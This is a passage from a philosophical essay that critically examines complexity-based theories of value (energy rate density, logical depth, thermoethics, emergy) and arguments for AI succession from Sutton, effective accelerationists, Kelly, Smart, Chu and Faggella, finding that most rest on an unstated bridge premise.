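Many other limits do not depend on mass. Waste heat warms the Earth according to the total power people use, and a crowded computer chip overheats because too much power flows through too small an area. Φm is the wrong quantity for such problems. Anyone using it as a limit must first show from physics or engineering that power per gram restricts the system.

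Limits rule out some options but do not rank the rest. If people could use no more than the 19 terawatts in Chaisson's figures, that would supply about 1.6 billion people at the North American level of 12 kilowatts per person, or 38 billion at the African level of 0.5 kilowatts. The two worlds would use the same power but differ greatly in population and in how people lived. Choosing between them, or finding a better option in between, requires judgments about welfare, fairness and the value of additional lives.

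### A sense of place

Chaisson himself gives cosmic evolution the last role, writing that it "grants humans a sense of place in the Universe". People could gain that sense without ranking anything, as with Christian's version of the story.

Psychologists could test whether the story has this effect by comparing people before and after they learn it. The effect may well differ from person to person. Kahane collects many examples of people who looked at the universe and felt worse. Blaise Pascal wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him, and the young Bertrand Russell thought people had to build their lives on "unyielding despair". But Frank Ramsey was unimpressed by the size of the stars because they "cannot think or love".

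A story about people's place in the universe should also be accurate. The broad sequence from stars to planets to life is well established, but the exact ranking by Φm is not, because it depends heavily on what one counts. A teacher could use the energy figures to show how much people depend on the Sun, or how recently they began to burn coal, without presenting the ranking as a measure of their standing.

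Kahane suggests a different way to think about that standing, which is to separate value from significance. A thing's significance depends on its share of all the value being considered. If there are no minds anywhere else, humans and other animals may be the only things of value in the universe, however little power they use. He regards this as more a burden than a compliment, because it would make preventing human extinction even more urgent. If the universe is full of other civilizations, we are less significant, but pain is still just as bad and a good life just as good for the person living it. Nobody yet knows which of these universes we live in, and we cannot find out by measuring the energy rate density of the things we know about.

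## Organized complexity as an intrinsic value

Even if energy rate density (Φm) is a bad standard of value, complexity measured in a better way might still be good in itself. The most careful theory of this kind comes from Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist in Lille. Their *Universal Ethics* (2019) argues that organized complexity has intrinsic value, whether it belongs to a person, a forest, a symphony or a machine. Vidal and Delahaye measure it by logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description.

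Charles Bennett, the IBM physicist who invented logical depth, had already suggested using it to judge good and evil. In a talk titled *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) proposed that a good deed might be one that creates something hard to replace. He hoped for a standard that did not revolve around human beings.

### Zeros, random digits and pi

Three strings of a million digits show how logical depth works:

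| String | Shortest program | Length of program | Running time | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Print "0" a million times | Very short | Short | Low |
| Random digits | Print the whole string, digit by digit | About as long as the string | Short | Low |
| Digits of π | Calculate π to a million places | Short | Longer | Higher |

The random digits have the longest description, but their logical depth is low because copying out a list takes very little calculation. Logical depth therefore distinguishes organized complexity from disorder.

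Vidal and Delahaye say that the digits of π have a large logical depth. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, says only that they may be deep, because nobody has ruled out an equally short program that produces them faster. A laptop can calculate a million digits of π in under a second, so the string is deep only compared with the other two.

A slow program does not necessarily have a deep output. A program could run for a year and then print a thousand zeros, but a shorter program would print them at once, and the output's depth depends on the shorter program's running time.

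Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, illustrate why the shortest program matters with a walker who finds a million binary digits of π carved into a tree. The odds of getting them by chance are 1 in 2 to the power of a million, so the walker would conclude that somebody had calculated them. A short program is a more plausible origin than chance, and its running time measures how much work that origin involved.

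Several short programs may produce the same object, so *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) gives a fuller definition. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. The extra bits are like unexplained coincidences, and a fast program with 20 of them is about a million times less plausible as an explanation of the object than the best one.

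Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", which states that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. For example, a flask of sterile broth will not suddenly fill with bacteria. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask becomes much deeper at once, and the billions of descendants that follow add very little depth.

The measure has two technical weaknesses. First, no program can calculate the depth of every object, although researchers have used approximations to classify images. Second, *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that some highly organized objects may have low depth because their organization lies in a long description rather than a long calculation. A novel might be an example, if no short program could reproduce the author's choices. Bennett could reply that a novel also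 contains regularities of language and human life, which would take a very long calculation to produce from scratch.

### The argument for valuing depth

Vidal and Delahaye's argument has roughly five steps:

1. An ethics for every kind of agent, including machines and extraterrestrials, needs a standard that does not depend on human interests.
2. People value living things, books, works of art and scientific theories, and want to prevent their destruction.
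3. What these things have in common is organized complexity, not the sheer amount of information in them.
4. Logical depth measures organized complexity well enough.
5. So organized complexity is good in itself, and agents should preserve and increase it.

This is a respectable way to argue, since philosophers often look for a principle behind judgments that people already make. But the principle has to explain those judgments better than its rivals do, and welfare also explains many of them, since people enjoy books and learn from them, and many animals can suffer. Welfare also applies beyond humans and would cover any machine or extraterrestrial whose life could go well or badly.

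Vidal and Delahaye give happiness a secondary place. They argue that pleasure and pain evolved because they help organisms survive, and so help preserve complexity, and that happy people are better at building skills and relationships. In most ordinary cases, then, the same choices promote both depth and welfare. To choose between the two values, we have to look at cases where they conflict.

### Three imperatives and five goals

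According to the theory, agents should preserve organized complexity, augment it, and "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a new piece augments complexity. Recording the piece helps preserve it, founding a music library protects many recordings, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects the libraries. A library's burglar alarm is not very complex, but it has instrumental value because it protects complex things.

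Copies matter much less than originals. Two identical books together have almost the same depth as one, so destroying one of a hundred copies does little harm, while destroying the last one is a serious loss. For the same reason, Vidal and Delahaye give special importance to endangered species, and they mention Noah, who saved a breeding pair of each kind.

They also allow some destruction. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked hard to compile large tables of prime numbers. Computers can now produce the same numbers quickly, so keeping the tables wastes storage. But spare copies can speed up later work, and destroying one may be a local loss even if the world as a whole loses nothing.

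This raises the question of how to add up depth across people, libraries or countries. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals. Suppose a government can either give two new libraries the same collection, with a depth of 6 units, or give them different books, with a depth of 10 units for one library and 1 unit for the other. The units are invented, and the example assumes that the depths of different books add up.

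| Goal | Same 6 units in both | 10 units and 1 unit | Better plan |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Depth of everything taken together | 6 | 11 | Unequal |
| Sum of the separate depths | 12 | 11 | Equal |
| Depth of the poorest library | 6 | 1 | Equal |
| Depth of the richest library | 6 | 10 | Unequal |
| Product of the separate depths | 36 | 10 | Equal |

Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among these goals. They fairly point out that people who want to maximize happiness face the same kind of choice. Still, no definite advice follows from the theory until someone chooses a goal, and depth alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

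When values conflict, they ask what would preserve and increase complexity at every level, from the individual to society. A murderer, for example, is a complex being who has destroyed another. Releasing the murderer would endanger more people, while an execution would destroy a second complex being, so they favor solutions that protect both the murderer and society.

Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that totalitarian societies would be preferable under their theory if they turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity, though they think democracies do better. They also acknowledge that a strict application would value a genius above an average person. They avoid this by supporting equal rights, partly because equality seems best for "global social efficiency". That makes equality instrumental, so the theory would require abandoning it if inequality produced more complexity.

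Vidal himself has since criticized this general style of ethics. In *Ethics and Complexity*, he and Heylighen object that theories that judge actions by their results assume a clear and unchanging measure of benefit. Logical depth is meant to be such a measure.

### Depth compared with energy rate density

Logical depth measures the past work that went into an object, while Φm measures how much energy flows through each gram of it now. Vidal and Delahaye note that a painting has no energy flowing through it, so its complexity is zero by Φm, Chaisson's measure. The two measures rank many pairs of objects in opposite order. Nobody has measured the logical depth of the objects in the table below, so the depth column follows Bennett's reasoning.

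| Comparison | Higher Φm | Probably deeper |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun or a fossil | Sun | Fossil |
| A gas flame or a manuscript in a drawer | Flame | Manuscript |
| A culture of *Azotobacter* or a frozen mammoth | *Azotobacter* | Mammoth |
| A lit filament bulb or a smartphone | Bulb | Smartphone |

Bennett argues that the Sun has low depth because it cannot keep records. The ratio of hydrogen to helium in its hot, churning gas still shows its age, but the gas quickly erases details such as where past sunspots were. A fossil keeps evidence of a long evolution, although nothing has happened inside it for millions of years.

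Depth measures the evidence of an object's history rather than the history itself. A volcanic rock may be a billion years old and still be shallow, because a computer could reproduce its uneventful past quickly. A forgery that matched a Rembrandt atom for atom would be exactly as deep as the original. Vidal and Delahaye sometimes write as if effort itself gave an object value, but their measure cannot detect effort that left no trace.

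Depth also distinguishes poorly among the products of civilization. At a conference, Bennett held up the pull-tab of a beer can he had found outside his hotel. He called it "trivial and worthless", but said it had probably made the ground where it lay nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, because such an object is so implausible without a civilization. Asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". If depth were the only intrinsic value, the tab would be worth almost as much as the palace.

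### Ostwald, thermoethics and emergy

Vidal and Delahaye contrast their theory with three attempts to base value on energy. The oldest comes from Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909. His "energetic imperative", from his 1912 book of that name, was to use energy and not waste it. This nearly reverses the rule that more Φm is better, since Ostwald would choose the LED bulb over the filament bulb that draws almost seven times as much power. But the value of efficiency depends on its purpose. A well-run poison gas factory wastes little energy, so some other value is needed to explain what is wrong with it.

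In *Xenology*, Robert Freitas (1979) developed a similar idea into a code of conduct called thermoethics, intended for meetings between humans and extraterrestrials who might be far more intelligent. His main principle is that living beings should "minimize the total entropy of the universe". From this he derives three duties, in order of priority: to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create. The last two resemble Vidal and Delahaye's imperatives, but Freitas ranks the duties, so nobody may destroy one thing merely to create another.

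Freitas's main principle, to minimize total entropy, is hard to take literally. Living things raise total entropy even as they build order, and stars raise it far more, so the best way to follow the principle would be to put out the stars. Freitas's real aim is to build up information and order locally, which is closer to valuing organized complexity than to minimizing total entropy.

Freitas's thermoethics also ranks beings, giving greater rights and deeper responsibilities to those that are more "negentropic" (roughly, more ordered). *Xenology* includes a limited right for higher beings to exploit lower ones. Under his Rule of Submission, a race should accept what a more ordered race does to it if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. The rule makes no separate allowance for the less ordered race's misery.

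The ecologist Howard Odum developed the third idea, emergy (with an "m"), which is the total solar energy that went into making something, directly or indirectly. If grass uses 1,000 joules of sunlight to store 1 joule, and a rabbit eats 10 joules of grass for each joule of flesh it gains, then each joule of rabbit has an emergy of 10,000 joules.

Emergy, like depth, measures what went into making something, but it measures energy instead of computation. Vidal and Delahaye object that smelting aluminum takes a lot of energy, although an aluminum ingot is not especially complex. Waste can also increase emergy, since a tomato from a heated greenhouse has more of it than the same tomato grown outdoors. And as computers become more efficient, the same calculation takes less energy, while the depth of the result stays the same.

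### Solis and "net positive" complexity

Ken Solis, who criticized Chaisson's measure, has his own ethics of complexity. Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, published in the *Journal of Big History*, defines the good as whatever "perpetuates or enhances net positive, deep informational artifacts and relevant processes". He calls this C-I theory and distinguishes three kinds of information:

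- **Syntactical information** is the way things stand in relation to one another. It is deepest in complex systems such as animals, ecosystems and societies, which have many layers of organization.
- **Semantic information** is what something means to an agent. A wooden cross is a simple object but can matter greatly to a Christian.
- **Surprise** measures how unlikely something is. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a discovery or a rare violin scores highly.

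Only complex systems have intrinsic value in this theory. Solis argues that novels, paintings and microprocessors are not complex systems, because they don't organize themselves, and that their value is instrumental. He also rejects logical depth as a test, partly because nobody can calculate it in practice. He adds that if a chip's depth includes all the work that went into its designers, the chip would be deeper than they are.

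Solis's main reason for giving complex systems intrinsic value is that without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. That makes complex systems necessary for ethics, but being necessary for something is a kind of instrumental value. The Sun is just as necessary, but he excludes it because people can't significantly affect it. That is a good reason not to worry about the Sun, but it doesn't explain why complex systems are good for their own sake.

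Solis's view depends heavily on the words "net positive". He gives two signs that a complex thing is not net positive. One is that it harms other complex or meaningful things intentionally or needlessly. The other is that it is a simpler system that substantially harms a more complex one; his examples include mosquitoes, smallpox and the plague bacterium. He explains that the "misery" they cause outweighs their value. This verdict is sensible, but it depends on suffering, which is not a measure of complexity. Whether a harm is needless also depends on which needs matter.

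The second sign could also count against people. Humans are part of the biosphere and presumably less complex than the whole, yet they harm it substantially. Solis would surely not class humanity with smallpox, but to explain why, he would need to say what is good about people besides their complexity.

Solis's later work seems to give agents a larger role. In *Complex-Information Theory* (2025), he discusses his theory of value under the heading "Agential Origin of Value" and writes that the well-being of things, including our brains, is a common basis for what we value. If value comes from agents and their well-being, complexity matters mainly because agents are complex.

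### Ethics beyond Earth

Other writers have turned to complexity because older theories seem too narrow to cover life on other planets. Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* reports that astronomers have agreed on protocols for announcing a signal from an extraterrestrial civilization but have no principles for what to do next.

Kelly Smith, a philosopher at Clemson University, earlier argued that reason is the main mark of beings with intrinsic value. In a 2014 article, *Manifest Complexity*, he asked whether complexity could be the foundation of an ethics for astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. Such an ethics could give a reasoning extraterrestrial the same standing as a human, whatever its body was made of. Anyone who adopted it would also have to explain why a complex alien fungus should count for less than either, or accept that it might not.

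Mark Lupisella, a NASA scientist and engineer, asked with John Logsdon in 1997 whether people need a "cosmocentric" ethic, one centered on the universe rather than on humans, before they settle on Mars. He has since suggested that the universe acquired value and meaning through the emergence of beings with culture. If he is right, a universe without such beings would have no value, however complex it was. Vidal and Delahaye, by contrast, hold that a deep object has value even if no one ever encounters it.

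Microbes on Mars would be a good case for their theory. If life began there independently, even a simple cell would contain a history found nowhere on Earth, and destroying the last of its kind would be a great loss. Many people feel that such microbes would deserve protection, though some would say this is because scientists could learn so much from them.

Bohlander, a legal scholar at Durham University, doubts that people can reach a universal ethics in this way. He observes that only humans have taken part in the discussion so far, however hard they try to avoid a human point of view. Vidal and Delahaye use a mathematical measure that extraterrestrials might also discover, but it was humans who decided to treat it as a standard of value.

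### Unity in diversity

The idea that order combined with variety is good is much older than computers. In 1686 Gottfried Leibniz wrote that God had chosen the world with the simplest laws and the richest phenomena, which sounds like a short program with an elaborate output. In 1725 Francis Hutcheson explained beauty as "uniformity amidst variety".

G. E. Moore gave a more general account in *Principia Ethica*, arguing that the value of an "organic whole" need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does bare consciousness, but that the enjoyment of beauty has a great deal. His account allows complex things to have value that their parts lack. It doesn't imply that a more complex whole is always better, because he judged each kind of whole separately and considered some very bad, such as the enjoyment of cruelty.

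Robert Nozick came closer to Vidal and Delahaye in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he proposed that a thing has intrinsic value to the degree that it is organically unified. The more varied the material and the more tightly it is unified, the greater the value. A crystal has little variety and a gas has little unity, so neither has much intrinsic value. The string of zeros and the random digits have low depth for much the same reasons.

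Nozick's measure, organic unity, can still rank things differently from logical depth. A good haiku may unify its images well in a few words, while a badly plotted novel may contain far more evidence of a long history. Organic unity fits judgments about art better in such cases, though it is harder to define. Both measures face the objection that some well-unified things are terrible, such as a prison camp that brings thousands of people, rules and tasks together under a single purpose.

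Moore suggested testing intrinsic value by imagining that a thing exists entirely alone. In one such test, two lifeless universes that nobody will ever visit each contain a crystal. The first crystal happens to encode a million digits of π, and the second encodes random digits. Vidal and Delahaye must say that the first universe is better, at least slightly. Readers who consider the two equally good probably value depth for what it brings to someone.

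### Useless depth, weapons and parasites

A result can have great logical depth and still be useless. Vidal and Delahaye cite the record of Bitcoin transactions as a practical link between logical depth and intrinsic value. Computers add a block to it by guessing numbers until one passes a test, which now takes more than 10²² guesses. The only use of the winning numbers is to prove that someone did this enormous calculation. If depth were good in itself, it would be worth running such a system even if nobody ever made a payment with it. The best reply is that the same electricity could support other work with more varied results. That may be true, but then part of the value comes from variety rather than depth.

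Bennett himself raised the case of weapons. A nuclear weapon is complex but not good, and he suggested judging it by its average consequences. Hiroshima lost a great deal of complexity within seconds, including private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble. This answer correctly implies that using the bomb was bad, but it is a less convincing account of why, since on this view the victims' agony matters only so far as it accompanied a loss of structure.

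Parasites are harder for the theory because they are alive and sometimes rare. The Guinea worm can grow to a meter long inside a person before it emerges painfully through the skin. Health workers have cut the number of human cases from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. By the rule for endangered species, each remaining worm becomes more valuable as the number of worms falls. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that the disease stops people from creating things, and that scientists can freeze samples of the worm. Bennett notes that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the history of life, so a few samples would preserve much of the worm's depth. The theory can accept eradication for these reasons, but the people who filter pond water to stop the worm do it to end the pain it causes.

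### Pain, death and a burning library

Most people would not hesitate to give a painkiller to an old dog that is in severe pain and has a few hours to live. The drug will not help the dog survive, and its brain will contain about as much evidence of its history with or without the drug. Vidal and Delahaye say that hurting someone is bad because it damages that being's structure and abilities, but this explanation hardly applies here. They could add relief from pain as a separate value, but then organized complexity would no longer be the single foundation they wanted.

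A more surprising problem is explaining why killing is wrong. Vidal and Delahaye condemn it because every person has a very high logical depth. Yet in their 2016 article they write that a living body and a newly dead one have almost the same computational content, because both have the same history. A killer who immediately froze the victim's body would therefore destroy very little depth. Vidal and Delahaye's third imperative supplies an answer, since a dead person can no longer create anything. But then the wrongness of killing depends on what the victim would have produced, which gives little protection to people too ill to produce much.

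A second copy of a digital mind, like a second copy of a book, would add almost no depth. But if both minds were in pain, there would seem to be twice as much suffering as if only one were. Bennett saw a similar difficulty and replied that real people's experiences barely overlap, so each death destroys something unique. When a listener asked whether every tree killed by a beaver was unique too, Bennett answered that somewhere between humans and bacteria, "the individuality of experience fades away". This is plausible, but it appeals to experience, and a toothache is no less bad because many other people have had one just like it.

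Finally, suppose a library that holds the only copies of thousands of manuscripts is on fire, with one guard trapped inside. Delahaye and Vidal call burning a library unethical because so many minds worked to fill it. Firefighters would save the guard first. The theory may allow this, because the guard is also the product of billions of years of evolution and can still contribute to society. But nobody can measure the depth of either the guard or the manuscripts, and by Bennett's reasoning about the pull-tab the two depths might be nearly equal. Most people decide without comparing them, because the guard, unlike the manuscripts, can suffer and die.

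These cases count against complexity as the only or most important intrinsic value, but they don't show that it has no value of its own. Someone could hold that suffering and well-being come first, and that a unique species or poem still deserves some protection even if nobody will ever benefit from it. They would then have to say how much protection it deserves. Bennett himself expected that an ethics based on mathematics would not appeal to many people.

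### Whether complexity has to rise

Vidal and Delahaye believe that complexity has grown over the history of life, and in their 2016 article they attribute this growth to memory. DNA, brains and writing store the results of earlier work, so later work can build on them. Under their ethics, however, a species or a library would have the same value even if complexity had never risen before or were now falling everywhere.

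The slow growth law limits how quickly depth can appear, which makes losses difficult to repair, but it does not imply that complexity will rise either. Bennett adds that depth can fall, as it does when a dead organism decays and the evidence of its past disappears. If anything, a decline would make the duty to preserve more urgent.

This independence gives the theory an advantage over arguments from Chaisson's curve, because no new finding about galaxies or fossils could undermine it, though no such finding could support it either. Its bridge premise has to rest on what people think about particular things, such as a language with three remaining speakers. If the language is worth recording for its own sake, linguists have a reason to record it whether the number of languages in the world is rising or falling.

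## The use of cosmic history in arguments for AI succession

Vidal and Delahaye's ethical advice would be the same if complexity stopped rising, but many people who favor AI succession rely on that rise in their arguments. AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the leading form of intelligence. The term also covers the view that this would be acceptable or good. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, an article for Vox, Sigal Samuel describes a subculture whose members see AI as our rightful heir and "the next step in cosmic evolution".

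Elon Musk has used similar language. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though a bootloader normally stays on the computer because it is needed for the next restart.

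Few of these writers use energy rate density (Φm). Kevin Kelly and John Smart draw on Chaisson's work. The founders of effective accelerationism also appeal to energy, but cite a different physicist and quantity. Richard Sutton, Ted Chu and Daniel Faggella argue from a general story of development and don't use Φm.

### Will happen, permissible, good

A person can believe that succession will happen without thinking it permissible or good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who expects superintelligent machines to take control from humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, though he fears human extinction more.

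An act can also be impermissible even if it would make the world better. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Similarly, even if a universe run by machines would be better, a company might have no right to bring it about without the agreement of the people the machines would replace.

Some philosophers accept succession only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and we should protect it from extinction. If a virus or climate change threatened to wipe people out, they think it might help to envision a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on.

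Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject AI succession but still want posthumans to take over from our species. These people hope to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

### Kelly and Smart

Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, uses Φm under the name "power density" in *The Rise of Exotropy*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). He prints a graph that he credits to Chaisson, with galaxies at the bottom and a Pentium chip at the top, and calls the chip the most energetically active thing in the known universe. Like Chaisson's own value for the chip, this claim depends on counting only the thin layer of circuits and not the rest of the laptop.

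To show how intense the chip is, Kelly compares it with a one-megaton nuclear bomb. He puts the bomb's energy at 10¹⁷ ergs, spreads it over a full second and gets about 10¹¹ erg/s/g, roughly the chip's value. But a megaton is about 4 × 10²² ergs. For a bomb of one tonne, which his result implies:

4 × 10²² erg/s ÷ 10⁶ g = 4 × 10¹⁶ erg/s/g

That is 400,000 times the chip's value, so his description of a Pentium as "a very slow nuclear explosion" is accurate only if "very slow" can cover a difference that large.

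Kelly soon moves from energy to "exotropy", his word for rising order, which he thinks resembles information. He admits that there are no useful metrics for it in things like brains, books and trucks. He does give some figures for stored information, and they rank things differently from Φm. He estimates that microbes alone carry about 10²⁹ bytes of genetic information, while all the digital storage in use held about 5 × 10²⁰. Chips lead by energy per gram, but by this estimate microbes were ahead of all digital technology by a factor of about 200 million. (At the 66 percent annual growth he reports, technology would need about 38 years to catch up.)

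Kelly's historical claim is that evolution and technology have an inherent direction. Reagle, in a review also titled *What Technology Wants*, notes that Kelly concedes his view of progress in biological evolution is unorthodox. Kelly makes his evaluative claim almost in passing, when he writes that everything "interesting and good in the cosmos" maintains itself against entropy. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that whatever maintains itself against entropy is good.

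Elsewhere in the book, Kelly gives a better reason to welcome technology: it lets more people use their talents. Mozart, for example, needed someone to invent the piano. This bridge premise is about opportunities for people, so it does not support replacing them, and Kelly does not argue that we should. He thinks of technology as a seventh kingdom of life alongside the other six.

Smart, a futurist, claims that the universe's leading systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter to create the next level of complexity. He calls this STEM compression, and the website web3.lu presents it next to Chaisson's measure, Φm. Smart cites Chaisson's values as evidence in a 2012 paper on the future of advanced civilizations. However, STEM compression does not necessarily raise Φm, because Φm divides energy by both time and mass.

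If a new device does a job with a tenth of the energy, a tenth of the time and a tenth of the mass, its Φm is ten times as high. If it uses a thousandth of the energy instead, with the same savings in time and mass, its Φm is only a tenth as high. Smart would count both devices as compression, although the second is better.

The trend also holds better for single operations than for whole societies. A modern chip uses far less energy per calculation than an early computer, but by Chaisson's figures, people today use about 17 times as much energy per gram of body mass as hunter-gatherers did. In his 2012 paper, Smart mainly predicts that advanced civilizations will shrink into ever denser computers and finally into something like a black hole. He doesn't need a bridge premise to predict this future, but anyone who wanted to call it good would need one.

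### Sutton's stages of the universe

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. He set out his view of succession in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

- No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
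- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. The last step of his argument is the least secure, because power depends on wealth, weapons, laws and allies as well as intelligence. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the cleverest humans rarely run countries. The lack of a world consensus also matters less than he suggests, because governments can agree to restrict one dangerous thing while disagreeing about almost everything else, as they did with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

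Cosmic history is not part of any of these steps. Sutton uses it to explain how people should feel. He says that from "the point of view of the universe" there have been four great stages: dust, stars, life and now designed entities. Living things are replicators, and people can make children without understanding how a child's intelligence works. Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they build, and so to be able to change them. He thinks "we should be proud" of starting this transition.

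The distinction doesn't fit today's AI very well. Engineers design the training process but do not fully understand the systems it produces, as Patel pointed out. Software is also easy to copy. Sutton defines a replicated thing as one that people can copy without really understanding it, so by his definition current AI is replicated.

Patel accepted all four steps and replied that they leave room for very different futures. Sutton had already said so, and had allowed that some of those futures would be bad. Elsewhere Sutton is less cautious. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as calling the outcome an "unalloyed good" for the world. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that AI can be viewed as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

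Those last words contain the whole inference, but it needs an unstated premise, something like "people should embrace whatever comes next in the universe's development". People have no obligation to embrace the brightening of the Sun, which is also a next step and will eventually make the Earth too hot for most life.

Sutton also suggests that we can choose whether to count AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and nobody would gladly hand them the future. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares controlling AI to having a button that switches off a disobedient child. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began his answer by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA". But people generally object to murder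 because the victim wanted to live, not because of the victim's DNA.

Sutton has other reasons for his optimism. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian under the tsar might have thought the same and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming before agreeing to it. Sutton also warned against people feeling entitled to have things their way because they were here first. Yet he agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. If he means that, succession would be permissible only with the consent of the people it affected, even if it were inevitable.

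### The thermodynamics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological growth, especially in AI. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who uses the name Beff Jezos (Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*). The movement's physics comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Jezos and bayeslord (2022). They cite Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how a flow of energy can push matter into new arrangements, but do not mention Chaisson. They are also interested in the total free energy a civilization captures, whereas Φm measures energy flow per gram.

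Effective accelerationists start from the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this. They say they want to speed up this process and follow the "will of the universe". They have no particular allegiance to biological bodies, and they expect intelligence to need other kinds of hardware to spread to the stars.

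The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, which Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. In a simple form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of exactly the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(W / kT)

Here W is the work lost as heat, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a molecule loses 10 kT of energy as heat while changing shape, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This explains why ash does not turn back into trees, but we can't use it to predict whether a forest will burn. England has extended the result to compare different outcomes, but their probabilities also depend on other things, such as how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. The physics therefore does not show that whoever uses the most energy will dominate the future.

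Increasing entropy would also be a strange goal. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,800 kelvin. A civilization that caught all of it and released it as heat at 290 kelvin would multiply the light's entropy by about 20, but so would a shell of dark dust at the same temperature.

Jezos and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by changing the goal. Their notes start with matter turning free energy into entropy, but when they describe the will of the universe, civilizations are turning free energy into "utility". Utility is presumably good for someone, but dust produces none, so thermodynamics cannot be what makes utility good.

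The notes at least state their bridge premise, that people should lean into the direction the universe favors. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the ecology, the patient still has no reason to accept the advice.

Such a trend gives little guidance, as a comparison with Smart's work shows. Smart expects the most advanced systems to turn inwards and become smaller, while Jezos and bayeslord want civilization to expand because "most free energy lies outwards". Both views appeal to what energy and matter have done since the Big Bang.

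### Chu and Faggella on humanity's purpose

Chu, a former chief economist of General Motors, argued in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* that humanity should create "Cosmic Beings", minds far superior to ours and free of the limits of organic bodies. *Book review* (Zimmerman, 2014) describes the book's three main themes as evolution, religion and the philosophy of Friedrich Nietzsche. Chu thinks cosmic history shows that humanity is a transitional species. His bridge premise is that people should be faithful to "cosmic creativity" rather than to the human body.

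Chu defends it partly by appealing to meaning. He thinks people who aim only at comfort are settling for too little. 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014) quotes him saying in a talk that year that the aim should be "not happiness of humankind, but to really justify human existence". It is hard to see who is asking for this justification, and we don't think a baby has to justify its existence by growing up to build something better than itself.

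Chu also argues, more practically, that an asteroid could destroy all self-conscious life on Earth, which would be a tragedy for the cosmos if such life is rare. This is a good reason to protect people and perhaps to settle other planets. It would also be a reason to create Cosmic Beings if they were the safest way to keep self-conscious life going, but by the same argument, the end of humanity would be part of the tragedy.

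Zimmerman reports that Chu regards humanity as an end in itself as well as a means to something higher. If people are ends in themselves, that limits what anyone may do to them for the sake of a successor. Zimmerman expects some readers to object that billions of people have not consented to the project. Chu answers calls for precaution by arguing that a strict rule would have blocked many of the most beneficial technologies of the past 150 years. But those technologies were beneficial because they helped people, and replacing humanity would leave no people to benefit.

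Chu is more careful than many later writers. He accepts that the project may fail and that its supporters may have misread cosmic evolution. He also warns against calling the project destiny, because totalitarian movements used talk of destiny to justify terrible deeds. These warnings are sensible, but they mean the project needs a justification that would hold even if its reading of cosmic history were wrong.

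Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closest to supplying one. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He organizes symposiums on the idea and hosts an interview series, *The Trajectory*, with 26 episodes about it so far. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now.

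Faggella claims that life has kept acquiring new powers, from the simplest organisms to humans. He calls this range of powers "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Shapiro (2026), who used to hold similar views, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Unlike Sutton, Faggella would welcome a successor only if it were conscious and kept expanding potentia.

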